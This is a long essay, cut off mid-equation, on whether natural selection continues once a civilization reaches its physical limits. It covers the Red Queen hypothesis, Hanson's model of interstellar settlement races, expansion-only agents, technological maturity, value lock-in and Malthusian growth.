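Leigh Van Valen argued in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) that selection would never run out of things to change. He had noticed in the fossil record that groups of related species seemed to die out at a steady rate, however long they had existed, as though adaptation made them no safer. To explain this, he assumed that the energy available to a community of species stays about constant. Any species that gets better at capturing energy must then take it from others, which have to improve just to keep what they had. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place.

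A civilization at its physical limits would also have a fixed total, but a fixed total does not guarantee that evolution continues. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith worked through a mathematical version of the idea in *Coevolution in Ecosystems* (1984) and found that, in an unchanging physical environment, evolution could either go on forever or stop.

Their model tracks each species' lag, the gap between its present fitness and that of the best type possible in its present surroundings. Evolution narrows a species' own lag and may widen its neighbours' lags. A simplified case shows how evolution could either continue or stop. If each advance widens the other species' lags by a combined amount equal to the advancing species' gain, the sum of all the lags never falls, and some species can always improve. If each advance widens them by only 90 per cent as much, the sum shrinks by a tenth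 of every advance, and evolution slows towards a stop.

Others have since questioned whether the costs balance so exactly in nature. In models that limit how far a trait can go, such as how fast an animal can run, evolution tends to come to a standstill. *Running with the Red Queen* argues that ordinary competition is unlikely to drive endless change, because competitors tend to become different from one another and so compete less. Contests between hosts and parasites are more likely to sustain change, since every new defence favours parasites that can overcome it. Among far-future agents, the nearest equivalent might be thieves and the owners they steal from.

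A standstill of this kind would not mean that selection had stopped, so steady values at the plateau would not prove that competition had ended. The average trait can stay constant because nothing is acting on it, or because selection and faulty transmission cancel each other out, which *Natural selection. III* treats as a balance between improvement and decay. Suppose that in each generation a copying error makes one agent in a million care about something other than efficiency, and that such agents leave 0.1 per cent fewer successors. Selection then keeps them at about one in a thousand for as long as the conditions last. The population looks stable partly because agents that depart from the winning type slowly disappear.

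### Agents that can see it coming

The experiments used bacteria, which do not know that they are competing. How well the findings apply to people, companies or intelligent machines depends on the particular result.

Price's equation applies to planners as well as bacteria, because it makes no assumptions about minds. If agents with certain values hold a growing share and their successors keep those values, the values spread, whether or not anybody understands why. However, the speeds measured in Lenski's bacteria don't apply to planners. Bacteria improve through random mutations, whereas a planner can work out an improvement or quickly copy a rival's, so differences in method among planners might soon vanish. Lenski's bacteria also had much to gain because they began poorly adapted to their environment. A civilization that already knew nearly every useful technique would have fewer improvements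 left to find, and selection would act mainly on differences in what agents want.

Planners, unlike microbes, can also compete for the sake of values that competition does not reward. A family that loves music and foresees its own decline can have as many children as its rivals and teach them all to love music. If every family did this, fitness would no longer correlate with values, and the selection term would fall to zero. The plan works best if the music costs little or can be postponed. A family that has to spend a tenth of its income on music every year is still at a disadvantage to rivals that spend that tenth on expansion, however well it plans.

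Foresight also lets agents make agreements. Even a custom such as late parenthood may hold selection back for centuries, and microbes in a flask have nothing comparable. But agents who can plan can also plan ways around an agreement. The microbial evidence therefore seems strongest against the narrow claim that selection must die away once resources stop growing. It is of little help in judging whether agents who dislike the result could prevent it.

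### What would stop selection

Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) lists three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival or reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Selection stops if any of these conditions no longer holds. A physical limit to growth does not by itself remove any of them.

Without variation, every agent has the same z, so the covariance is zero. Uniformity is harder to maintain than to reach, because a variant carried by one agent in a million is enough to restart selection. Maintaining it would take near-perfect copying, which might be possible for digital minds, or a constant search for deviants.

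Selection also has no lasting effect if variation is not passed on. Suppose every agent's successors match the population's previous average. Then Δz is that average minus z, and the transmission term exactly cancels the selection term. If successors keep some fraction of their predecessor's difference from the average, the overall change is that fraction of the selection term. Passing on a tenth would stretch the 13,800 generations to about 138,000, which would greatly slow a takeover but not prevent it. A lack of inheritance would also make it harder to preserve today's values, because agents whose successors do not resemble them cannot pass on good values any more than bad ones.

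The remaining way to end selection is for traits to make no difference to survival or share. Agents may still fare very unequally, as long as how they fare is unrelated to what they value. A disaster that strikes at random, for example, kills without selecting. Ending births and deaths is not enough if some owners' holdings still grow at the expense of others', because selection can be measured in units of wealth instead of numbers of agents. The island's rule of one daughter each meets the condition, but only while everyone obeys it. Lenski mentions a small example of how the condition can fail. The outflow of a chemostat should remove all cells at the same rate, but cells that stick to the vessel wall stay behind, which gives them an advantage.

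## Selection at the frontier of settlement, and what ends when it closes

While there are empty star systems within reach, agents who arrive sooner claim more. Once every system has an owner, arriving sooner gains nothing. Closing the frontier therefore ends selection for speed of settlement, even though a limit to growth does not end selection in general. Whether that is good depends on how the race to settle has changed the population by the time it ends.

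### Why only the fastest stay at the edge

Much of the argument about this race goes back to *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which the economist Hanson (1998) modeled space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis and then launches "seeds", craft that can found new colonies elsewhere. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a system nobody has reached. He also assumes that colonists start out with varied values, that no central power restrains them, and that descendants take after their ancestors.

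Each colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches and how far to send its seeds. A longer stay pays for more seeds, and a colony with more seeds can aim farther, since it can afford to lose more on the way. Let R(s) be the colony's resources after s years, C the cost of a seed, and A(x) the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive a flight of x light-years. The expected number of successful seeds is then

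G = R(s) / (C × A(x)),

and the time from one landing to the next is s + x/v, where v is the speed of the seeds. If G is above 1, the colonists could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther and still replace themselves. Some of them eventually will, and their descendants will pull ahead of everyone else. A stable leading edge therefore consists of colonists who advance as fast as they can with G at exactly 1.

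In an invented example of the trade-off, seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in ten survives each 10 light-years of flight.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light-years) | Years from landing to landing | Speed of advance (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 100 | 20 | 500 | 0.040 |
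| 400 | 300 | 24.8 | 648 | 0.038 |
| 500 | 400 | 26.0 | 760 | 0.034 |

Colonists who launch after 300 years advance fastest, and 99 of their 100 seeds die on the way. Colonists who stay for 400 years advance only about 4 per cent more slowly, but after a million years they are more than 1,700 light-years behind, and others have taken the good systems ahead of them. Any spending that doesn't add speed has a similar effect. If a colony spends a tenth of its capital on music, it can launch only 90 seeds, which have to land after 19.5 light-years. That slows the advance by about 1.4 per cent, or about 550 light-years over a million years.

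In the example, the best time to launch is when local growth begins to slow, which is also one of Hanson's general results. He found that colonists would give up a great deal of resources for tougher seeds. If a seed were half as likely to fail over each short stretch of flight, 10 could replace 100, so a colony would spend up to ten times the resources on each. With larger numbers, a million such seeds could replace a trillion ordinary ones.

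Some colonists fall behind through bad luck, and in time most of the settled volume lies far behind the edge. Hanson worked out how colonists behind the edge would act if they kept their ancestors' values. Each generation would stay longer before launching. If the colonists couldn't make their seeds any tougher, they would send more of them at lower speeds. As empty systems became scarce, they would accept poorer ones and put more resources into finding out which were still free. Because they would still be trying to reach the edge, each colony would put nearly all its capital into seeds at about the same time, and few colonists would stay to build anything lasting.

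Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. He wanted to explain why the sky looks empty even if aliens once passed through, and his explanation requires that these resources be left behind. The paper's title therefore suggests more destruction than the model predicts. Hanson did not estimate what share of all resources the race would consume, and his equations allow it to be very small.

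Hanson acknowledged that his paper left out several possibilities. Slower waves of colonists with different values might follow the fast one and live on the resources it had left. Colonies might also coordinate or agree on property rights. Wei Dai, who had commented on the paper, suggested that rival regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. In an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that an interior would stay untouched for very long, but he thought it would take a model to tell.

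### The people left at the oasis

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, written ten years later, gives more attention to the interior. It describes life near the edge of settlement a million years from now, and Hanson put at least a 5 per cent chance on his assumptions fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants. The frontier is as harsh as in his earlier work. Colonists there spend little on luxuries, and those who have fallen slightly behind take wild risks to catch up.

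The new element is that a departing colony may leave behind a few people who give up on the race. This takes very little from the colony, so a lineage that does it now and then can stay competitive at the edge for a long time. The people who stay can develop their own system and later send seeds to the deserted systems around them. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed system has a strong defensive advantage, so whoever stays first can stay indefinitely. The old frontier region would then become "lively and full" instead of dead and empty.

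Who lives there depends on how common each type of colonist was at the edge when it passed and on how often that type left anyone behind. Suppose type A makes up 90 per cent of the colonists at the edge but leaves people at 1 per cent of its systems, while type B makes up 10 per cent and leaves people at half of its own. B then has settlers at 5 per cent of all systems and A at 0.9 per cent. If both spread equally well into the deserted systems, B ends up with about 85 per cent of the region.

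Selection at the frontier disfavours leaving people behind, but Hanson thought it did so only weakly, so the choices of those who stayed could be fairly arbitrary. He left open what later competition among them would favour. This is a considerably weaker conclusion than the wildfire comparison suggests. A region's lasting inhabitants need not have the values that prevailed at the frontier, although they descend from colonists who were fast enough to compete there.

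### Expanding first and spending later

Agents can also plan for the closing of the frontier. Suppose two neighbouring civilizations start to spread at the same time through an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives. The other consists of expansion-only agents, sometimes called locusts, which want only more growth and resource use. The first civilization can keep pace by building probes first, expanding at nearly the greatest possible speed, and turning to happiness only when nothing is left to claim. Until then, the two civilizations behave almost identically.

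They would differ slightly, because the happy civilization's probes have to carry its goals with them. A probe that can find its way to another star, mine it and build copies of itself needs an enormous store of information. Instructions about what to do afterwards might add a billionth to that store, and they could be as short as an order to obey later messages. The store is only a small part of the probe's mass, next to its engines, fuel and shielding. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be 0.01 light-years behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years, which is less than four light-days. Differences in dust or in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

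The affectable universe is finite, so selection has too little time to turn this small penalty into a large difference. In an infinite universe, the slower probes would eventually lose their place at the frontier. After a trillion trillion light-years they would trail by a trillion light-years, and the faster probes would long since have surrounded them. The argument also assumes that the instructions survive copying, which error-correcting codes might ensure.

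The reason to burn resources also weakens as space fills up. An early system can be the ancestor of thousands of others, so burning it for speed may gain far more than it loses. A system claimed near the end has few possible descendants, and the last system has none. Agents that want to use their resources would cut back well before the last system. They would burn a system only if they expected to gain more than one other system on average, whereas expansion-only agents would burn it for any gain. The two therefore differ only where burning a system gains something, but less than one system. Nobody seems to know how much of the universe falls into that range, which is probably the main thing to find out.

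The plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, because its followers have to consume resources and spread for billions of years and then stop. People are bad at this kind of patience, but designers who could write a probe's goals directly might find it much easier to build in. A civilization would also need a good share of the frontier at the start, because copying a rival's methods lets it keep its share but not enlarge it.

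Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, made a similar argument without relying on space travel. Whatever an agent wants from the distant future, it has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them now. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people, for example, would not begin by making people happy while a rival expanded unchecked. Selection would then favour agents that care about the distant future over those that don't, but it would not favour any particular goal for that future. He thought history had gone differently because animals do not reason backwards from distant goals and parents cannot give their children exact copies of their values. He expected both obstacles to disappear if people built systems that planned properly and could pass their goals on intact.

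Christiano also concluded that the future would probably be more altruistic than the present, which is harder to accept. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that fanatics care about the distant future too. In one of his simulations, people with values like Christiano's start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group rises to about a fifth of the population and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford admits that a lasting advantage for the fanatics is implausible, but he finds it just as implausible that the first group would have a lasting advantage over every fanatical group. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show a gap in Christiano's argument, because good and terrible agents can both care about the future,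 and expansion-only agents do too.

### Fewer generations

Selection of the kind Hanson described needs many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances between stops, which gives evolution many chances to work. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier outlined how a civilization could send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system. If most probes fly straight to their final destinations, selection has few generations in which to act.

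Selection has a much larger effect when probes travel in short hops than in long ones. With hops of 20 light-years, crossing 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, takes 5,000 generations. A type that gains 0.1 per cent on its rivals in each generation multiplies its ratio to them by about 150 over that journey. If the same journey takes two hops, the ratio rises by 0.2 per cent. Probes travelling between galaxies might make more stops, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. In a calculation that Sandberg reports, a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86 per cent farther if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed. Over 100 billion years, it would go through at most about 100 generations, which would multiply the ratio by 1.1.

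Hanson's 2008 chapter rules out such long launches by assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in a single voyage, because the risk of failure grows with distance. The strength of selection at the frontier may therefore depend on how well a probe survives collisions with dust. Sandberg's estimates suggest that the risk is either low enough for a few probes to get through or so high that a civilization would have to launch huge numbers of probes that take few resources to build, with little in between. He also assumes perfect conversion of matter into energy and very accurate aim, so long launches are far from certain.

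A race can have lopsided results even without much selection. When two groups start from the same place with the same technology, Sandberg finds that the richer one wins everything. It sends probes of equal mass to the same targets and uses its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but if the richer one finds out, it can do the same and still get there first.

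A poorer group can sometimes beat a richer one to a distant target by gathering resources nearby first. In one of Sandberg's cases, the richer group launches directly at a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive after 214 if it first spreads through nearby space and pools what it finds for a faster launch. It can win only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have used the same plan and won, so Sandberg calls its direct launch a strategic mistake.

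If settlement works this way, the values that prevail would be those of whoever was rich, quick or secretive when it began. They would prevail through historical accident, and gradual selection for speed would have little effect.

### What the last bit of speed costs

Whether racers would burn much also depends on how much energy it takes to go faster. Suppose a civilization turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With no losses, the energy available is (1 − f)Rc², where R is the total mass and c the speed of light. Launching the probes, of total mass fR, takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the ratio of a moving body's total energy to its energy at rest. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f. The civilization could therefore launch half its matter as probes at 87 per cent of the speed of light, or a tenth of it at 99.5 per cent.

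Rivals trying to outpace each other would not necessarily burn everything they have, because the time they save by going faster shrinks more quickly than the energy needed grows. This holds even though no finite amount of energy is enough to reach the speed of light.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Matter converted into energy per kilogram of probe | Years to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
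| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 21 kg | 1,001 |
| 0.9999 | 70 kg | 1,000.1 |

The last step more than triples the energy and saves less than a year. A probe that has to brake with its own rocket needs even more energy, because it must also carry the braking fuel. Near the speed of light, each nine added to its speed (from 99 to 99.9 per cent, for example) requires about ten times as much energy. Dust and radiation also become more dangerous at higher speeds, and Sandberg expects them to set a practical speed limit beyond which more resources are of little use. By his figures, one solar system contains enough matter to send 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes to each of 10 billion stars at 96 per cent of the speed of light.

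Racers who rely on starlight may also be unable to waste most of it, because they can collect it only as it arrives. A million-year race across the Milky Way could use about one five-thousandth of the Sun's remaining light, and a much smaller fraction of the light remaining in the longest-lived stars. This limit doesn't apply if colonists can convert matter directly into energy, for example with small black holes.

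The better case for large-scale waste involves numbers of ships. Once everyone travels at the speed limit, an agent can still improve its chances by launching more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, or by sending warships with them. Suppose two owners each hold half of Galaxy 1 and both want Galaxy 2. They burn amounts a and b on ships and divide Galaxy 2 in proportion to what they burned. The first owner ends up with

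(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

If the first owner burns slightly more, it loses one unit and gains b/(a + b)² units for each extra unit burned. When both owners burn the same amount, this gain is 1/(4a), which equals the loss once each has burned 0.25, so neither then benefits from burning more or less. Together they have destroyed half of Galaxy 1 to split Galaxy 2 evenly, a split they could have agreed to without burning anything. Ten equal owners would burn nine-tenths of Galaxy 1.

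These figures assume that burning 1 per cent more improves an owner's odds against its rival by 1 per cent. If it improved them by only 0.01 per cent, two owners would each burn half a per cent of what they held. Burning resources for speed is probably closer to the second case, at least near the speed of light, while burning them on fleets of ships could be closer to the first. The physics of near-light travel therefore makes it unlikely that racers would burn most of their resources for speed alone, but it doesn't determine how much they would burn in other ways.

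### Waste that everyone regrets, and waste that some agents don't mind

The two owners of Galaxy 1 would both like to stop racing for Galaxy 2. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed to split Galaxy 2 without a race. Like the parties to an arms race, they could avoid this loss with a credible agreement, although making one over such distances would be hard.

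If one owner is instead an expansion-only agent, which cares only about how much of Galaxy 2 it gets, it burns its entire half of Galaxy 1. If Galaxy 2 is the last prize, the other owner's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then gets 29 per cent of Galaxy 2 and finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy in all, while the expansion-only agent gets 71 per cent of Galaxy 2. An agreement to split Galaxy 2 evenly would reduce the expansion-only agent's share to half. It would also let that agent keep its half of Galaxy 1, but this is worth nothing to it when there is nowhere left to expand, so the other owner has no bargain to offer.

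This is the limit of expanding first and spending later. The strategy-stealing assumption is the general claim that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. It is most plausible when the rival also wants resources to use. A machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would regret burning a galaxy it could have made into paperclips, but an expansion-only agent would not. The other owner could match such an agent by burning its whole half of Galaxy 1 and would then get half of Galaxy 2, but it would end up with less than if it had let the rival gain ground. Matching makes sense only if there is much more to win later.

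Copying can fail for other reasons. An agent may refuse to lie or cause suffering when a rival is willing to. It may have fragile people to protect, or want to think for a century before launching anything, which gives a rival travelling at near-light speed a lead of nearly 100 light-years. Whether these are handicaps depends on which rivals exist, since a ruthless agent with scruples or fragile dependants of its own may be no better placed.

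Since agreement cannot restrain expansion-only agents, the remaining option is to keep them from arising or becoming powerful. That may require close control over what people build and how fast they grow, and a power able to enforce such rules could itself do great harm. That power would also have to act early. Hanson argues that while the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, its later and better ships can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, this threat weakens, and after enough varied colonists have left at high speed, nobody can catch up to reward or punish them. A civilization could therefore lose control of its frontier as it nears its limits at home, just before competition on the frontier begins.

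It is also uncertain how bad a future full of expansion-only agents would be. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and if that kind of intelligence brings consciousness, many of them might be conscious. But nobody knows whether intelligence does bring consciousness, so this seems a poor reason to let them win.

### After the last system has an owner

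The frontier closes first in the interior and last at the outer edge. Once every system in a region has an owner, a faster ship no longer wins territory there unless agents can use speed to take what others hold. Where they cannot, the covariance between speed and an agent's share in Price's equation falls to zero. An owner that keeps investing in speed then gains nothing from it, and a settler who spends a tenth of its capital on music no longer falls behind in the race for land.

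Once the frontier closes, selection stops favouring the traits that won the race to settle it, but any of those traits that no longer make a difference stay as common as they were. If settlement took thousands of short hops, the owners of the last systems to fill would descend from long lines of winners, and many of them might want only the next system. If it took one or two long flights, the owners would mostly be those who were richest or launched first, with whatever values they happened to have. In Hanson's version, where some colonists stay behind, much would depend on which of the early colonists left somebody at home.

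Once no empty systems were left, patient agents who had expanded first could begin to pursue their original goals, if they still held them. Neighbours who wanted only to expand would also hold their own territory, and would still want more.

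## Whether the end of invention protects values or exposes them

Patient agents whose goals survive the race for territory must then preserve them for a very long time. While invention continues, a new weapon or a more efficient way of running minds could ruin an agent that has held its territory safely for a million years. That danger ends once nothing important is left to invent. But disruption from new inventions may also have kept any one way of life from crowding out the rest.

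### What technological maturity assumes

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This Technological Completion Conjecture is the main reason to expect technological maturity, the state in which nearly every possible useful technology has been found. The order of research affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does, because neglected research becomes easier as instruments and theory improve. Bostrom counts as technology any useful information that people can pass on through culture, including double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running a meeting. A mature civilization would therefore have little left to learn about government, policing or engines.

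Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that nobody could build every possible machine. If a machine is a row of 35 parts, each chosen from 100 kinds, there are 100³⁵, or 10⁷⁰, possible machines, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the Milky Way. Sandberg therefore takes the conjecture to cover only significant capabilities, including those a civilization could develop if anyone wanted them. Small improvements might still turn up among the untried designs long after the last important discovery, much as Lenski's bacteria were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations.

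The conjecture could be false. Bostrom notes that a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or within reach but never developed. Research might also stop early, leaving a civilization stagnant before it reached maturity. Such a civilization could still have a technological revolution if research resumed.

Some civilizations might want to stop inventing early, because a few undiscovered technologies could destroy them. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found none that worked completely. Bans worked best when the equipment was large and easy to see, few people wanted it, and a single authority made the decision. Many independent agents have no such authority, so they would probably find it hard to stop research by agreement. If they failed, they would reach maturity with the dangerous technologies available to them.

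Even if every route leads to the same technologies, the route a civilization takes may matter a great deal. The order of discoveries can affect who is powerful when the last important one arrives, and Bostrom notes that having a capability does not determine how anyone will use it.

### The case for protection

Forethought argues that stability would increase well before invention ended. Discoveries would become rarer as fewer remained to be made. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid the mistakes that now make them lose power, and droughts and epidemics would rarely surprise anyone.

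*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which Forethought summarises, argues that rulers could also preserve their goals directly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. A government that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of the army and police. It would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places. Because the working systems may change as they learn, the government would regularly reload the original to check them. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

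Storage is probably the easy part. Suppose the government keeps nine copies of an exabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁸ bits) and compares them once a year. Each bit has a 1 in 100 million chance of flipping between checks, which is about the error rate that *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives per letter of DNA per generation. A majority vote corrects any bit unless it has flipped in at least five copies. Over a trillion years, the expected number of uncorrected errors is about one ten-millionth. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so a saboteur or a flaw shared by all nine computers could do far more harm than random errors.

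Rulers could build a trillion-year institution in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Periods that double like this cover a trillion years in 37 steps, and a regime with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting throughout. If the risk instead stayed at 1 per cent per decade, the regime would have only an even chance of surviving 690 years. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk roughly halving at every step. The end of invention would remove one source of risk but leave any rivals in place.

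Yudkowsky gives a different reason to expect stability. In reply to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics, he asked how much pressure there would be. Companies compete and go bankrupt, and some start new companies, but a new company only loosely resembles its parent. If each new company keeps three-quarters of whatever sets its lineage apart from ordinary companies, the accumulated effect can never exceed four generations' worth of selection (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + ... = 4).

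Tiny self-copying machines would have the opposite problem, because they would inherit accurately but hardly vary. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled all of them. A mutant would then almost certainly fail to work, so it could not pass on a slight improvement. Some faults might spread without any change to the instructions, for example if a defective robot arm built another with the same defect. Yudkowsky imagines a lucky fault that shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. Starting from one machine, about 233 doublings would produce more machines than there are atoms in the Milky Way. In that time, the ratio of faulty machines to normal ones would rise by less than two parts in a million.

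The machines would run out of material at that point. Further selection would require many of them to keep dying and making room for new ones, but durable machines might not die for billions of years.

### Time for selection to finish

Assadi also expects invention to slow down, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A practice that helps a society at one level of technology may be useless at the next. Rapid technological change therefore leaves the practice no time to spread everywhere, but if technology stops changing, selection has time to finish spreading it.

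Suppose a way of organising society has a 1 per cent advantage, meaning that the ratio of its users' resources to everyone else's grows by 1 per cent a year. Its users would need about 920 years to go from 1 per cent of all resources to 99 per cent, because the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. In a technological era of 50 years, the ratio would grow only 1.65-fold, raising their share from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the next era may then turn the advantage into a handicap.

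Constant change would slow such a takeover without ruling it out. If each 50-year era randomly gave the practice a 1 per cent advantage or a 1 per cent handicap, it would typically take about 340 eras, or 17,000 years, to gain or lose as much ground as it would gain in 920 years of steady advantage, with gains and losses equally likely.

Technological change also protects against selection only when a practice's advantage depends on current technology. Wanting many children, or always reinvesting rather than consuming, might be an advantage in nearly every era. Such a trait would take about 920 years to spread, with or without invention. A practice with an advantage of 20 per cent a year would need only 46 years and could take over within a single era. Assadi's argument is therefore stronger for particular institutions than for broad traits like an appetite for growth, which may already be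 spreading.

Assadi's evidence that competition is weak today is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Assadi admits that the example is controversial. Even if it is right, it shows only that a practice that makes economies less competitive can survive for some decades, as one would expect if selection took centuries.

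Assadi and Forethought both think a mature civilization might stay the same indefinitely. In Assadi's version, a set of practices takes over and stays dominant because no technological revolution changes what works. Forethought expects the lasting values to depend much more on who held power before the civilization stabilized. Finding a mature civilization unchanged after a million years wouldn't by itself show which of them was right.

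### Perfect copies of different originals

Exact copying keeps new types from appearing, but it also preserves any differences between the first types, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. A kind of space colonist that was very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier without any mutation.

Yudkowsky's conditions apply to the evolution of complicated new structures, which takes many successive improvements. By his figures, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and another gene that depends on it can begin to spread only after that. Replacing people who love music with people who don't requires no new structure, because both kinds already exist.

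Better copying could even strengthen selection among societies. Selection has little cumulative effect on companies because they inherit too little from one another. A constitution that an AGI stores, checks and restores would stay the same for millions of years, and a society could copy it exactly into every territory it acquired. The technology that protects a society's values from drift would therefore also provide the reliable inheritance that Assadi's argument requires and that today's institutions mostly lack.

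If two such societies begin with equal resources and the ratio between them shifts in favour of one by one part in a million each year, that society will have 99 per cent of the total after 4.6 million years. Over a trillion years, a yearly shift of five parts in a trillion would be enough. Rivals at technological maturity would probably use much the same designs and perform almost equally well, but on this timescale even a tiny difference in performance may give one of them nearly all the resources.

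Exact equality would not protect every type either, if agents died and chance decided who replaced them. In the standard model of a population of 1,000 with two equally common and equally successful types, one type and its values disappear after about 1,400 generations on average, through chance rather than selection.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the longer paper, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would still go through natural selection. They might not if a strong defensive advantage let each keep its original share. Forethought also suggests that AGIs could enforce treaties. Each side would have to verify that all the other's military and police machines would comply, perhaps by examining their neural weights. But if such a treaty banned only conquest, the more efficient society could still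 buy territory from the other.

### When no strategy is best

A competitor's success may depend on who else is around, although the discussion so far has assumed that the better competitor is better against everyone. In a world of builders, raiders and guards, for example, raiders do well among builders, who have no defences, but badly among guards, who protect themselves and recover what raiders have stolen. Builders do better than guards because they put no resources into defence.

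Consider a model with three types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the other. Each type's annual growth rate is 1 per cent multiplied by a difference: the share of the type it beats minus the share of the type that beats it. If the three types start out almost equally common, they take turns being slightly ahead, with one full cycle lasting about 1,100 years. Selection continues indefinitely without any type winning permanently.

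How long this lasts depends on the payoffs. If a win adds slightly more than a loss takes away, the swings shrink and the population settles into a steady mixture. If a win adds slightly less, the swings grow until one strategy becomes so rare that an accident wipes it out. Whichever of the remaining two beats the other then takes over. At maturity the missing strategy might come back, since everyone would still know how to use it.

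The end of invention would also fix the set of possible strategies. Bostrom observes that any closed system with a finite number of states must either settle into one of them or return to states it has been in before. But a civilization has so many possible states that the stars might burn out before it repeated one exactly.

Values need not cycle along with strategies. A music lover could be a guard for one millennium and a builder for the next, and still love music. Values would rise and fall with strategies only if agents could not switch strategies or refused to, as a builder might refuse to become a raider. Builders who refused would be at a disadvantage whenever raiding was more successful, but they would do well again once there were many guards.

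### Changing on purpose

Error correction prevents accidental changes to values, but agents may also choose to change them. Assadi describes digital minds that would be easy to modify to suit their work. Competition might favour minds that concentrate better, enjoy work more or have a stronger fear of doing badly. Just as whales lost their feet, these minds could lose goals that do not help them compete.

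An agent that loves music has a good reason to refuse a change that would end that love. It may have less reason to refuse the same change in a worker it is building, especially if rivals are building better workers. If those workers later gain power, the values of those in charge will have changed even though every original agent kept its goals.

People might also alter themselves to prevent any later change. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt, and suggests that social pressure could lead others to make their political or moral beliefs permanent in the same way. Suppose one person in 10,000 makes an irreversible choice like this each year. After about 6,900 years, half of the population has done so, even if the choice brings no extra wealth or children. Open-minded people would become a minority without any selection, because the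 choice can't be undone.

Values are harder to protect from the effects of experience than from copying errors. Shulman considered emulations, which are software versions of human brains. An owner could test a saved emulation exhaustively for loyalty and then run many copies of it. The copies would start with the same motives, but different experiences might change them in different ways. Shulman proposes that the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, so that fresh copies can replace them before their values diverge.

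Protecting values by regularly deleting copies loses whatever each copy has learned. That loss would probably be smaller once invention had ended, since a new copy could start with nearly all useful knowledge. But regular deletion also creates the steady supply of vacancies that Yudkowsky thought durable machines would lack. Each lineage keeps its share of the population if every deleted copy is replaced by a new copy of the same original, but if the vacancies go into a common pool, they work like the lottery on the invented island. Among minds that last a year each, a lineage with the winning family's advantage could then grow from a tenth of the population to half in 45 years.

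## Whether population growth returns everyone to subsistence

On the invented island, a lottery held the population at 1,000, so everyone stayed comfortable whichever family was winning. Without a rule like that, parents who can afford more than two children may have them, and each generation can be larger than the last. Malthus thought such growth would always push living standards back to subsistence. Several writers expect the same to happen to a civilization at its physical limits, especially if its members are minds that can copy themselves almost instantly.

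### More technology, more people

A small model captures the argument. Let output per head be

y = A(R/N)^a,

where N is the number of people, R is the resources they work with, such as land or energy, and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly output per head falls as people crowd onto the same resources. Let s be the subsistence income. The population grows while y is above s and shrinks while y is below it, so it settles where y equals s, at

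N = R(A/s)^(1/a).

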